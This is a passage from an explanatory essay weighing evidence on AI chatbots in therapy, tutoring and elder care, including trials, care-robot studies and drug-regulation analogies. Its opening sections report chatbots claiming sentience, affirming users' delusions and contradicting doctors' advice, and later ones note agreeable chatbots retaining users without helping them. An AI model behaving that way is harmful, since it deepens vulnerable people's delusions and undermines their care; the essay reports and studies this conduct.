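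Such cases show that a chatbot can respond terribly to a person in danger, but they rarely show that the person would otherwise have lived. It is also hard to attribute deaths to human care. About a quarter of people who die by suicide in the United Kingdom had been in contact with mental health services in the previous year, but few people would conclude from this that the services caused their deaths.

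Reports of "AI psychosis" describe users whose delusions begin or grow during intensive chatbot use. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this happens when a vulnerable user meets a system that tends to agree with people and to make things up. For example, a man who suspects that strangers are following him might ask a chatbot about it, get a sympathetic reply that treats the idea as plausible, and return with more evidence.

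The best evidence on this process comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, which analyses more than 390,000 messages from the chats of 19 users who said that chatbots had harmed them. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in about a fifth of their messages. The researchers sought out people who reported harm, so their findings don't measure how common such conversations are. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in individual patients. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) describes how a chatbot supported a patient's delusions and gave advice that conflicted with the doctors'. The clinicians concluded that the chatbot had contributed to the patient's deterioration but was not the main cause of the psychosis.

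Newer models may be safer, but being newer is not evidence that they are. OpenAI updated ChatGPT in October 2025 to handle distress better, but Diel and colleagues cite early independent analyses that still found risks of harm.

### How often people get worse in human therapy

Human therapy leaves some people worse off too. To measure this, researchers give clients the same questionnaire before and after treatment, and count someone as having deteriorated if the score worsens by more than measurement error could explain. The usual threshold is

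1.96 × standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

where reliability runs from 0 to 1 and describes how consistently the questionnaire measures the same person. For the PHQ-9, a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.84 give 5.5, so a rise of six points or more counts as deterioration.

Studies using this kind of measure usually find that 5 to 10 per cent of adult clients get worse. Pim Cuijpers and colleagues (2018) pooled trials of therapy for depression and found a median deterioration rate of 4 per cent among people in therapy and 11 per cent in the control groups. Therapy therefore seems to prevent more deterioration than it causes, although few trials reported deterioration rates. When Mike Crawford and colleagues (2016) surveyed more than 14,000 people who had received psychological treatment in England and Wales, about 5 per cent reported lasting bad effects.

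These rates leave out many people who quit therapy early, some of whom must have quit because it was making them worse. They also cover worsening of every degree, most of it far less serious than a suicide attempt. A fair comparison would need the share of chatbot users, and of a control group, who got worse by the same threshold. The chatbot trials mainly report average improvements, which don't show how many people got worse. Slingshot's 57 per cent doesn't show this either, because people who fail to respond have not necessarily deteriorated.

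### The missing rate of serious harm

Nobody knows what share of users a chatbot seriously harms. The four trials in the table and Sahab and colleagues' trial gave AI to about 600 people in total. Even if none of them had come to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 200, and higher still among the suicidal and severely ill people whom most of the trials excluded.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure does not measure how many of them ChatGPT harmed, and the conversations may have kept some of them alive.

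News reports and court cases can't supply the rate either. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If 100 million Americans use chatbots and their risk is average, about 14,000 of them will die by suicide in a year even if chatbots have no effect. A 1 per cent rise or fall in their risk would change that number by about 140, which a collection of individual cases wouldn't reveal.

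AI companies have records of the conversations but seldom learn what happened to the user afterwards. Hospitals and coroners record those outcomes, often without knowing that the person had used a chatbot. The clinicians who treated the patient with manic psychosis suggest that doctors should routinely ask patients which chatbots they use, how often and for what. The answers would start to connect the two sets of records, though researchers would still need a comparison group of similar people who don't use chatbots.

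## How well and how safely does AI teach and look after people?

AI teaching is easier to judge than AI counselling because a school can take the software away and test whether a pupil has learned fractions. Several large trials of AI teaching reported results in 2026. Elder care has fewer trials, and most of them tested robots and sensors much simpler than today's chatbots.

### Three trials of AI tutors

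Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the 48 maths classes spent half their lessons on Guided Learning, a mode of Google's chatbot Gemini that mostly asks questions instead of giving answers. Teachers planned each lesson, had pupils work with the chatbot in pairs, and then led a class discussion. These classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, which would move a pupil from the middle of the year group to the 60th percentile.

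Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, but that figure is high only because pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically progress slowly. The conversion implies that an ordinary year adds 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations. The true effect could be from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Google ran the trial on its own product, so it is reassuring that an outside firm wrote and scored the tests. However, the AEA RCT Registry lists only 1,423 pupils in the balanced panel, so about a fifth seem to lack one of the two test results. The trial also can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the devices, the pair work and the more structured lessons.

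In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly assigned year groups in 18 Tennessee middle schools to practise on the Khan Academy website during daily remedial maths sessions. Pupils could decide how much to ask the site's AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints but not answers. Over two school years, the programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as Khan Academy practice achieves without AI.

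Nearly every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil wrote to it on a third of practice days and in 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were mostly bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts and attempts to get the solution. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but this had no detectable effect on how much pupils wrote. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tool is ready for a keen pupil, but "most students don't use it that way."

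The third trial found that access to an AI tutor harmed students. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. They randomly assigned half of 30 instructors to add an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o to their course websites. Within the same course, students in sections with the assistant got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students in sections without it, and took part much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Grades fell more than twice as much for students who were the first in their family to attend university as for other students.

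This result is hard to explain by students' use of the assistant. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15 per cent of students with access ever used it, and 40 per cent of those used it only once. If all the harm came through users, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations on average (0.37 divided by 0.15), enough to take a typical student to the bottom of the class. Offering an assistant may have encouraged students to use ChatGPT more, or led instructors to teach differently. With only 15 instructors in each group, some of the gap could also come from differences in how strictly they mark.

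Maryland had planned to offer the assistant to all 40,000 of its students. The university has put the wider launch on hold, and its provost, Jennifer King Rice, told Inside Higher Ed that the study had produced no clear findings (Palmer 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*).

### Why the results differ

A fourth trial helps to explain the spread. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors in statistics, data analysis and similar subjects designed their own AI tools with technical help. Some built coaches that answer questions with questions, and others built role-plays in which students interview a simulated client. Classes with these tools scored 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations higher in supervised exams than classes that had to wait a term for them.

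| Trial | What teachers did | Use of the AI | Measure | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, Google and Fab AI | Built lessons around it | About 15 hours in eight weeks | Independent maths test | +0.26 |
| Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low | Supervised practice, but left pupils to ask for help | Messages on a third of practice days | Standardised maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
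| Maryland, Liu and colleagues | Switched it on; most kept the default settings | 15% of students ever used it | Course grades | −0.37 |
| 19 universities, Li and colleagues | Designed a tool for their own course | Varied widely | Supervised exams | +0.26 to +0.32 |

The effects were larger where teachers made the AI part of the course. This fits the idea that human direction matters, but the trials differ in other ways too. Instructors in the 19-university trial had volunteered to build something and had proposed a design before the random draw, so they were probably keener than average. The analysis also dropped two classes that did not carry out their plans and ten whose exams might have let students use AI. The second exclusion is sensible, but the researchers had not planned it in advance.

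The results also depend on what the control groups received. In Tennessee, they had a teacher for every four to eight pupils, and most of their schools used other maths software. An AI tutor has less to add there than in rural Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce.

The Sierra Leone and Tennessee results may also be closer than they look. Tennessee's pupils were all in remedial classes, and in Sierra Leone weaker pupils gained much less than stronger ones. Google estimates that a pupil there who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06, similar to the overall result in Tennessee. Novelty may also have helped in Sierra Leone, where the trial lasted only eight weeks, compared with two years in Tennessee.

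### Better homework and worse exams

The best-known warning about AI in schools comes from a 2023 experiment with nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups practising maths. One used a plain GPT-4 chatbot, another used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and a third had only books and notes. According to KQED, pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than the third group, but scored 17 per cent lower on a later test without AI. Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127 per cent more practice problems correctly than the third group, but did no better or worse on the test.

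The plain chatbot got only about half the problems right. Today's models are much more accurate, so they might mislead pupils less, but they might also do more harm by making copying even easier. The hint-giving version had the correct solutions in its instructions, so its better result came partly from accuracy and not only from withholding answers.

Evidence from China points the same way over a longer period. Researchers followed 26,811 secondary pupils and found that homework scores rose by 18 per cent after pupils adopted AI, while monthly exam scores fell by 20 per cent within six months, according to Fortune (2026). The pupils most affected finished their homework quickly and accurately, as they would if AI was doing it. But the researchers did not randomly assign pupils to use AI, so those who were already losing interest in school may have been the ones who started using it. *Epistemic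 Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes the study as quasi-experimental, meaning that the researchers tried to rule out other causes statistically.

Other experiments found no harm, or even a benefit. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students who had earlier access to AI help with mathematical proofs scored higher on homework than the other students, but about the same on an exam without AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students with AI learned about a quarter more from a single study session than students without it, and that some of the advantage remained a week later.

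Giving students unrestricted access to an AI tutor sometimes works better than withholding answers. Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students either a textbook alone, an AI tutor from the start, or the same tutor only after a period of independent reading. The students with unrestricted access did best, beating those who had to read first by 0.21 standard deviations. The students were preparing for an exam with a reward for doing well, so they had a reason to use AI to understand the material, whereas a fifteen-year-old who wants to finish homework has a reason to use it to avoid thinking.

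### An hour with AI and an hour with a tutor

Human tutoring is one of the most effective things a school can buy. It improves learning by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars a year per pupil. The Tennessee programme cost about $15, excluding the pay of the staff in the room, whom the schools already employed.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison of AI with human tutors. Students took practice papers for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, before and after spending an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. The AI tutors raised scores by 6.2 percentage points more than the videos did, or nearly two extra correct answers out of 27. Their students gained 0.6 points less than those with human tutors, a gap small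 enough to count as equivalent by the study's standard. Given the margin of error, AI could be about 2 points worse than human tutors, which would be a third of its benefit over the videos. The researchers could not establish equivalence on the verbal questions alone.

A session with the cheapest AI tutor used about 7 cents of computing, and the most expensive AI tutor cost $21, compared with $75 an hour for a human. The technical obstacle to automating a tutor seems mostly gone for a motivated adult who has an hour to prepare for a test.

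That describes few of the pupils in Tennessee, though. StudentBench invited about 70,000 students, and its analysis covers fewer than 2,400 of them. It also excluded sessions in which people made little effort or kept switching to other windows, but a school can't exclude pupils who do this. School tutors are also paid to notice when a pupil has stopped trying, a skill that a one-hour session with volunteers hardly tests. Handshake, the company behind the study, runs a careers platform for students and sells services to AI developers, so it has some interest in showing that AI tutors work.

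### AI that advises the tutor

Tutor CoPilot, an AI tool developed at Stanford University, helps human tutors during online sessions. When a pupil gets stuck, it suggests what to ask or explain next, and the tutor decides whether to use the suggestion. In a 2024 trial by Rose Wang and colleagues with about 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. Among pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, the gain was 9 points. Tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers.

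At about $20 a year per tutor, this is a cheap way to improve weak tutoring. It does not make tutoring cheaper, because each session still takes as much of the tutor's time. Mastery in this trial meant passing a short quiz at the end of a session, which is less demanding than an exam months later.

A British trial by Google and the maths platform Eedi came closer to saving labour. In five secondary schools, AI wrote the tutor's messages and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. The tutors approved about three-quarters of the drafts with almost no changes, and pupils did at least as well as those whose tutors wrote everything themselves. If a reply takes a minute to write and 15 seconds to check, one tutor could in principle serve four pupils at once. But this saving depends on tutors checking quickly, and after approving many good drafts in a row they may read the next one less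 carefully.

AI assistance for teachers can also make teaching worse. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a randomised trial that gave classroom teachers an AI assistant for tasks such as planning lessons and giving feedback. Their pupils became less motivated, and pupils of weaker teachers scored lower in final exams. With Tutor CoPilot, by contrast, the weakest tutors gained most. The difference may be because Tutor CoPilot gives advice during a conversation that the tutor still has to conduct, whereas a teacher can have the AI write a whole lesson plan.

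### Robots in nursing homes

Japan has subsidised care robots for more than a decade, so its nursing homes offer the best evidence on how these robots affect staffing. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka (2021) studied 860 homes. Homes that buy robots may already be richer or better run, so they used differences in regional subsidies to isolate the robots' effect. Homes with robots employed more care workers and nurses, mainly on flexible contracts, and had less difficulty keeping staff. Regular nurses earned somewhat less per month, perhaps because their duties had become lighter.

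Their later study, from 2024, followed homes over time and linked robots to less use of physical restraints and fewer pressure sores. Staff also spent more of their effort on tasks that need human touch. These are associations, and well-managed homes could be more likely both to adopt robots and to give better care. Many of the machines were sensors and lifting aids with little AI.

This is encouraging for residents and staff, but less so for the problem of rising costs. A home that buys robots and hires more people per resident will provide better care at a higher cost, which is reasonable to want but doesn't move care out of the stagnant sector.

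The anthropologist James Wright saw much less benefit when he spent months in a Japanese nursing home for his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). Staff soon gave up on a lifting machine called Hug because wheeling it from room to room took too long. Pepper, a humanoid robot, was supposed to lead exercise sessions, but residents joined in only when a care worker stood beside it and copied its movements. Staff also had to watch residents with Paro, a robotic seal. One resident tried to remove its fur, and another became so attached that she would not eat or go to bed without it.

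Wright concluded that the robots added to the work, since someone had to move, clean, start, explain and store them. One home can't show what happens on average, and staff may get faster with practice. Still, both he and the economists found that the robots did not reduce the need for staff, though they disagree about whether the staff's time was better spent.

### Companions for older people

In an unusually careful trial of Paro, a robotic seal, Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some had 15-minute sessions with Paro three times a week for ten weeks, some had the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and the rest had their usual care. In video recordings, residents with Paro showed more pleasure and less agitation than those with usual care, and talked more than those with the switched-off seal. A standard agitation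 questionnaire showed no difference between the groups. The benefit seems real but small, and some of it may come from having something soft to hold.

Evidence on talking companions is weaker. In 2023 New York State's Office for the Aging reported a 95 per cent reduction in loneliness among users of ElliQ, a tabletop device that starts conversations and suggests activities. But there was no comparison group, and people who disliked the device may have returned it or ignored the survey. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in controlled experiments that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. However, they tested adults recruited online and measured changes over minutes or days, while an older person who lives alone may be lonely for years.

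Human company can cost less than people might expect. Maninder Kahlon and colleagues (2021) trained 16 people aged 17 to 23 to telephone people who received meals at home in Texas. The callers had no professional qualifications, and most calls were short. After four weeks, loneliness among the 120 people they called had fallen by 1.1 points more than in a control group, on a scale from 3 to 9. A useful trial of an AI companion would compare it with calls like these rather than with a waiting list or no company.

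### Falls and alarms

In a trial by Ronald Shorr and colleagues (2012), 16 hospital units either received training and support to use more bed alarms or carried on as before. The first group used alarms far more often, but its patients fell just as often. The alarms were simple pressure sensors. Modern cameras with AI can detect a fall or a risky movement more reliably, but staff still have to arrive in time to prevent the fall or help the patient up.

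False alarms can make a fall detector less useful than its detection rate suggests. Suppose the 100 residents of a care home have 150 falls a year in total, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them, missing about eight. If it also gives one false alarm a week for each resident, it will sound about 5,300 times a year, and 97 per cent of those alarms will be false. Staff who are already short of time will start to respond more slowly. A manager who relies on the detector to cut night staff could then leave residents less safe, even if the detector is as accurate as its maker claims.

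### Small children

Research on AI and small children has focused more on teaching than on care. Ying Xu and colleagues (2022) had 117 children aged three to six listen to a story, some with a voice assistant that asked questions along the way. These children understood the story about as well as those who answered a human's questions, and better than those who only listened. Reading a story is a small part of a nursery worker's day, and the experiment did not test whether AI could keep a toddler safe. A trial of that would be hard to justify ethically.

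### Which harms matter in each field

The main risk in teaching is that students learn less. The loss is gradual, and good homework can hide it for months, but schools can detect it with an exam and usually have time to respond. In elder care, a missed emergency may be obvious within hours but impossible to put right. A school can therefore try an AI tutor in a few classes and stop if scores fall, whereas a care home needs stronger evidence before it lets an AI detector replace a night worker.

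The Turkish pupils had come to rely on answers they could not get in the exam, and the resident who would not eat without Paro relied on an object that could break or go to another home. Teaching is partly meant to end a pupil's dependence. For a person with dementia, however, a comforting attachment may be worth having, and the harm is that they might lose the object.

Isolation worries people most in elder care. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that robots would probably reduce older people's human contact, because care homes under financial pressure would use them to save on staff. The Japanese employment figures count against this so far, but those homes received subsidies for the robots and could not easily cut staff below the legal minimum. Families may also visit less often once a device talks to their relative every day, and staffing data would not show this. A milder version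 of this problem appeared at Maryland, where students who used the assistant were more likely to say they asked their instructors fewer questions.

AI in both teaching and care also produces intimate records. In Sierra Leone, Google recorded every conversation, more than 113,000 messages, with consent from parents and pupils, and removed personal details before analysing them. A sensor in a nursing home may record someone undressing or using the toilet, and a resident with advanced dementia can't agree to this or ask for it to stop. But refusing the sensor has a drawback too, since staff may instead open the bedroom door every two hours through the night.

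### Does human direction improve results?

Comparisons between trials suggest that human involvement matters, but trials that vary the human's role are better evidence, and their results are mixed. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials in which primary pupils used an AI reading tutor either alone or with a person beside them. According to LA School Report, pupils working alone used it for an average of about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, when schools had planned two half-hour sessions. Having a person there increased use, but reading scores did not improve.

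More thorough supervision seems to work better. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 boarding schools in India that all had Khan Academy, and found large gains from helping schools to organise and supervise its use. The software was not generative AI, but the obstacle was the same as in Tennessee, where pupils had a capable tool and made little use of it.

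Some of this direction can come from the software's design, although requiring pupils to open a chat doesn't ensure that they think. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested ways of bringing an AI tutor into maths practice with more than 6,000 pupils, including requiring them to use it after a mistake. AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right. A week later the gains were small and uncertain, and the results were most encouraging where the tutor was built into the practice routine.

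Teachers can also direct the AI without sitting beside each child. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, an AI maths tutor available to 6,000 pupils in Arizona in 2025–26. Teachers chose which problems to assign and to whom, and half of the pupils solved at least two a week, a high rate for educational software. Those pupils scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less. They may simply have been more diligent, so the figure is weak evidence that Goblins taught them anything.

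Elder care has no equivalent experiments, but Pepper's exercise classes and South Korea's CareCall phone service both depended on staff, who kept the classes going and followed up worrying calls.

What the person does in such an arrangement matters more than what it is called. Maryland's instructors could choose the course materials and switch the assistant into a tutoring mode, but only two finished the term with that mode on. The instructors in the 19-university trial had meetings every two months, workshops and technical support, and many kept revising their tools. This work takes skill, and it either takes time away from other work or costs extra.

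In the most successful school trials, a teacher still taught every class. The AI improved what pupils got from the lesson but didn't reduce the hours of labour, which limits how much it can save. None of these trials tested whether AI can relieve cost disease in teaching. To test that, a trial would have to give some schools AI and fewer teachers per pupil, and check whether their pupils learned as much as pupils in other schools.

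## Does a shortage justify deploying AI on weaker evidence?

Nobody knows how often therapy chatbots seriously harm their users, and a trial large enough to find out would take years. Meanwhile, some people who need a counsellor can't get one. Regulators and health services have to decide whether to let people use AI on today's evidence or make them wait for better evidence.

### The harm done by waiting

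Suppose a counselling system would prevent 50 suicides a year and cause 10. Delaying its release by two years for extra testing would then result in 80 more deaths than releasing it now. If it were released, the ten deaths a year would lead to lawsuits and news stories, because each family could point to a conversation. Nobody could name the 50 people the system had saved, or would have saved had it not been delayed.

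Officials therefore have more to fear from approving a bad product than from delaying a good one. *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman's 1977 article on American drug regulation, quotes a head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who said the agency could not find one congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug. Hearings that criticised approvals, he said, were too frequent to count. The FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and Seidman's sources in the agency blamed one sceptical official who could block them.

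Human care does harm too. Some clients get worse in therapy, and even Allison Pugh, who argues for the value of "connective labour", told Fetterolf in the interview *The Unique Magic That Happens When Two People Come Together* that "well-intentioned people in bad settings" do much of the harm. A fair comparison is between AI and the hurried counsellor a client would actually see, or no counsellor if the client would not see one.

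### What slower drug approval cost

Drug regulation has long involved a trade-off between delay and safety. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe, the US Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked, as well as that it was safe, which they already had to show. Congress also removed the time limit on the FDA's decisions and gave the agency control over human trials. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) examined whether patients had gained from the new law.

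The number of new chemical entities, which are drugs with an ingredient never sold before, fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To test whether the number would have fallen without the law, Peltzman fitted a model to the years before it, using the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed to predict the number of new drugs. For the years after the law, the model predicted about 41 a year, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

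Having fewer new drugs would not hurt patients if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors stop prescribing a useless drug as they learn about it, so if the drugs introduced before 1962 had been useless, demand for them should have dropped within a few years. Demand hardly dropped, and he concluded that the 1962 law cost patients the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases. In Seidman's summary of the figures, the law saved about $100 million a year in wasted spending and cost $350 million to $450 million through fewer drugs, less information and weaker competition.

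The FDA replied at Senate hearings that the number of truly important new drugs had been stable for 22 years, and Peltzman objected that its list of important drugs was subjective. Senators rejected Peltzman's use of sales to measure value, because doctors often prescribe badly. One of his own checks is also less favourable to him than he allowed. Using reviews by the American Medical Association, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 (20%) as ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, but only 9 of 94 from 1964–70 (about 10%). He discounted this drop because it narrowly missed statistical significance, and because the money wasted was about the same fraction of the drugs' value in both periods.

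The pharmacologist William Wardell challenged the FDA more effectively by comparing individual drugs. He found that British doctors had useful medicines earlier than American doctors did, with little added harm from side effects. An FDA official later withdrew the agency's claim that Americans were missing nothing of value.

Peltzman's paper did not cover safety. In a 2024 article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the authors wrote that they knew of no study showing that drugs are safer now than in the thalidomide era. That is weak evidence that the law failed, since it may have made drugs safer without a study showing it. By contrast, *A History of Adverse Drug Experiences* (2003) argues that unsupported claims multiply when companies can sell drugs without proof, and that later enforcement can't protect consumers from those claims.

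Regulators can approve a product faster without accepting weaker evidence. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, but those vaccines had gone through randomised trials with tens of thousands of people.

Peltzman's argument is harder to apply to chatbots because it relies on buyers noticing when a product doesn't work. An agreeable chatbot can keep people coming back without helping them, and the Turkish pupils with plain GPT-4 solved more practice problems while learning less. Also, a drug that the FDA holds back reaches almost nobody, whereas people who can't get a specialised therapy chatbot can still use ChatGPT. This favours releasing the specialised chatbot early if it is safer than ChatGPT, but none of the trials so far has shown that it is.

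### "Better than nothing"

For her book *The Last Human Job*, Pugh carried out about 100 interviews, mainly with therapists, doctors and teachers, and also spoke to people who design AI for them. She spent 300 hours observing clinics, schools, therapy sessions and a robotics laboratory. According to Thomé (2025), in *The Irreducible Link*, Pugh distinguishes three arguments that people use to defend automating this work:

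- AI is "better than nothing" where staff are short.
- AI is "better than humans" because, for example, it spares people from another person's judgement.
- AI and humans are "better together" if each does what it does best.

Whether AI and humans are "better together" depends on what employers do with the time AI saves. In the Beauty at Work podcast interview *Can AI Replace Human Connection?*, Pugh said many doctors are delighted with software that writes their notes, but the chiefs of medicine she spoke to planned to use the saved time to give those doctors more patients.

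Pugh has taken seriously the idea that a machine could be "better than humans". In 2018 she wrote in the New Yorker about Timothy Bickmore, a computer scientist who built a virtual nurse for patients on low incomes. The California Health Care Foundation's *The Virtual Nurse Will See You Now* (2018) summarises her article as arguing that human interaction sometimes stops patients from getting the care they need. A patient who is ashamed to repeat a question to a doctor may ask a machine three times.

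Allison Pugh objects to the "better than nothing" argument because employers create the poor service that AI is compared with. She told Eisenberg, in *Allison Pugh on the Bonds That Sustain Us*, that nobody sets out to automate a good relationship with a therapist. Employers, she said, script and hurry the work until it goes badly, then decide they might as well automate it. When a clinic cuts appointments to ten minutes, it lowers the standard that a machine must meet.

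Louis Kim, a former Hewlett-Packard executive who now studies hospice care, put the opposite case to her on the podcast. He described a thought experiment from an AI forum in Rome. For the same money, a developing country could have 100 hospitals with no human staff, or 20 hospitals with one or two people in each. The two options would do equal good in total if each unstaffed hospital did a fifth as much good as a staffed one. Some ethicists at the forum answered that a society that has to make this choice has already gone wrong. Kim replied that this doesn't help a grandmother in a distant nursing home whose only visitor is a caregiver who comes every other week.

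Pugh agreed with both points, but warned that solving the grandmother's problem with a robot would entrench the inequality that caused it. She thought the danger was smaller when individuals make this choice than when policymakers do. That seems right, because policymakers, unlike a grandchild, can influence the supply of care workers.

### A break-even calculation

"Better than nothing" is a claim about people who would otherwise have nothing, but a free chatbot also attracts people who could have seen a counsellor. Let p be the share of users who would otherwise get nothing, and g their average gain. The remaining users, 1 − p, give up human care and lose l on average. Let h be the added expected harm per user. Then

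net benefit per user = p·g − (1 − p)·l − h

and the chatbot breaks even when

p = (l + h) / (g + l)

Suppose, for illustration, that g is 4 points on some scale of wellbeing, l is 6 and h is 1. Human care is then worth 10 points more than nothing, and the chatbot provides 4 of those points before its harms are subtracted. Break-even is 7/10, so the chatbot does good on balance only if more than 70 per cent of its users would otherwise have gone without care.

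| Gain (g) | Loss (l) | Harm (h) | Share who must otherwise get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 70% |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 90% |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 90% |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 100% |

In a complete shortage, p is 1 and l drops out, so the chatbot is worth having if g is greater than h. A shortage therefore justifies weaker evidence about how the AI compares with a therapist, since a provider no longer has to show that it is nearly as good. It doesn't justify weaker evidence about harm. The New Republic's *Rural America's Mental Health Crisis Can't Be Solved by Robots* similarly argues that some care is better than none only if it can plausibly be called care and doesn't add risks that leave people worse off.

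The gain is also easy to overstate. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that studies report that chatbots reduce loneliness, but a therapist doesn't necessarily aim to send a patient home feeling less lonely. Therapists try to build a capacity for relationships, which a questionnaire given right after a chat won't measure.

### Do chatbots crowd out human care?

Crowding out, a fall in human provision caused by the availability of AI, can turn a net gain into a net loss without any change in the chatbot. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot, and 200 of them would otherwise have seen a counsellor. With p at 0.8, the total is 3,200 − 1,200 − 1,000, a net gain of 1 point per user. The local council then decides it needs fewer counsellors and closes a clinic that would have treated another 200 of these users. Now p is 0.6 and the total is 2,400 − 2,400 − 1,000, a net loss of 1 point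 per user.

A survey of users after the closure would not detect this. Those 200 people would truthfully say they had no other help, so the chatbot would look more necessary than before. The correct comparison is with the services that would have existed without the chatbot.

No published study appears to have measured crowding out by comparing similar people or places with and without access to AI. The most direct evidence is a survey of 1,805 American adults aged 18 to 49 that Michiko Ueda ran in October 2025. Among those who had ever seen a mental health professional, 28.4 per cent said they had gone less often since they began using AI for the same purpose. Some would have gone less often anyway, because they had recovered or lost their insurance. The respondents also seem unusually keen on AI. Thirty-five per cent used it for mental health support more than once a week, a much higher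 rate than KFF's poll found even among young adults.

In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 81 per cent of users who were not in care and 56 per cent of those in care agreed that AI replaced some support they would otherwise seek. "Support" could mean a friend, a sister or a therapist, so these answers don't give a value for p. About 16 per cent said AI was their only source of support. They were more attached to it and relied on it more than other users, but were no more distressed.

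Other users keep their therapist and add a chatbot, and the formula doesn't account for them. One participant in twice-weekly therapy used AI to get to the main problem before each session, which saved time in the session. In an American Psychological Association survey of 1,242 psychologists, three in four said that patients had talked about using AI, according to Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026). But psychologists no longer hear from patients who left therapy for a chatbot.

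AI could plausibly crowd out some human care. *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025) found that people compare the two, and that affordability is central to whether they intend to see a therapist. A free chatbot is therefore likely to attract people who can only just afford therapy. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) lists replaced or delayed care among the harms that scholars have warned about but not yet measured. There is even less evidence on whether employers cut staff, and the Japanese nursing homes that bought robots hired more people.

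### What the average leaves out

The formula averages harm across users, which hides rare but severe harms. Suppose one death or serious injury counts as a loss of 1,000 points, an arbitrary weight. If this happens to one user in 1,000, h is 1, as in the example, but at one in 200, h is 5. That is more than the whole gain, so the chatbot does net harm even where nobody can get a counsellor. The therapy chatbot trials so far are too small to rule out the higher rate.

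People may disagree even when they know the rate of harm. Cooper and colleagues interviewed 24 experts on health technology, ethics and policy about a hypothetical therapy bot that cures a severe, otherwise untreatable illness but endangers the lives of a few users. Some accepted it, while others had serious reservations. Adding up points lets one person's gain offset another's loss, and with chatbots those people may be very different. A mildly anxious student might gain a little while someone with delusions loses a great deal.

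Consent protects people less than usual when they have no alternative. Thalidomide reached Americans before the FDA had approved it, because the law let companies hand out experimental drugs almost without supervision. Doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets and gave the drug to about 20,000 patients. They had no legal duty to tell those patients it was experimental, and ten babies were born with deformities. An AI provider can at least tell people what it hasn't tested. But someone with no other help might accept even a much worse product, so their agreement is poor evidence that the risk is reasonable, although taking the option away wouldn't make them any freer.

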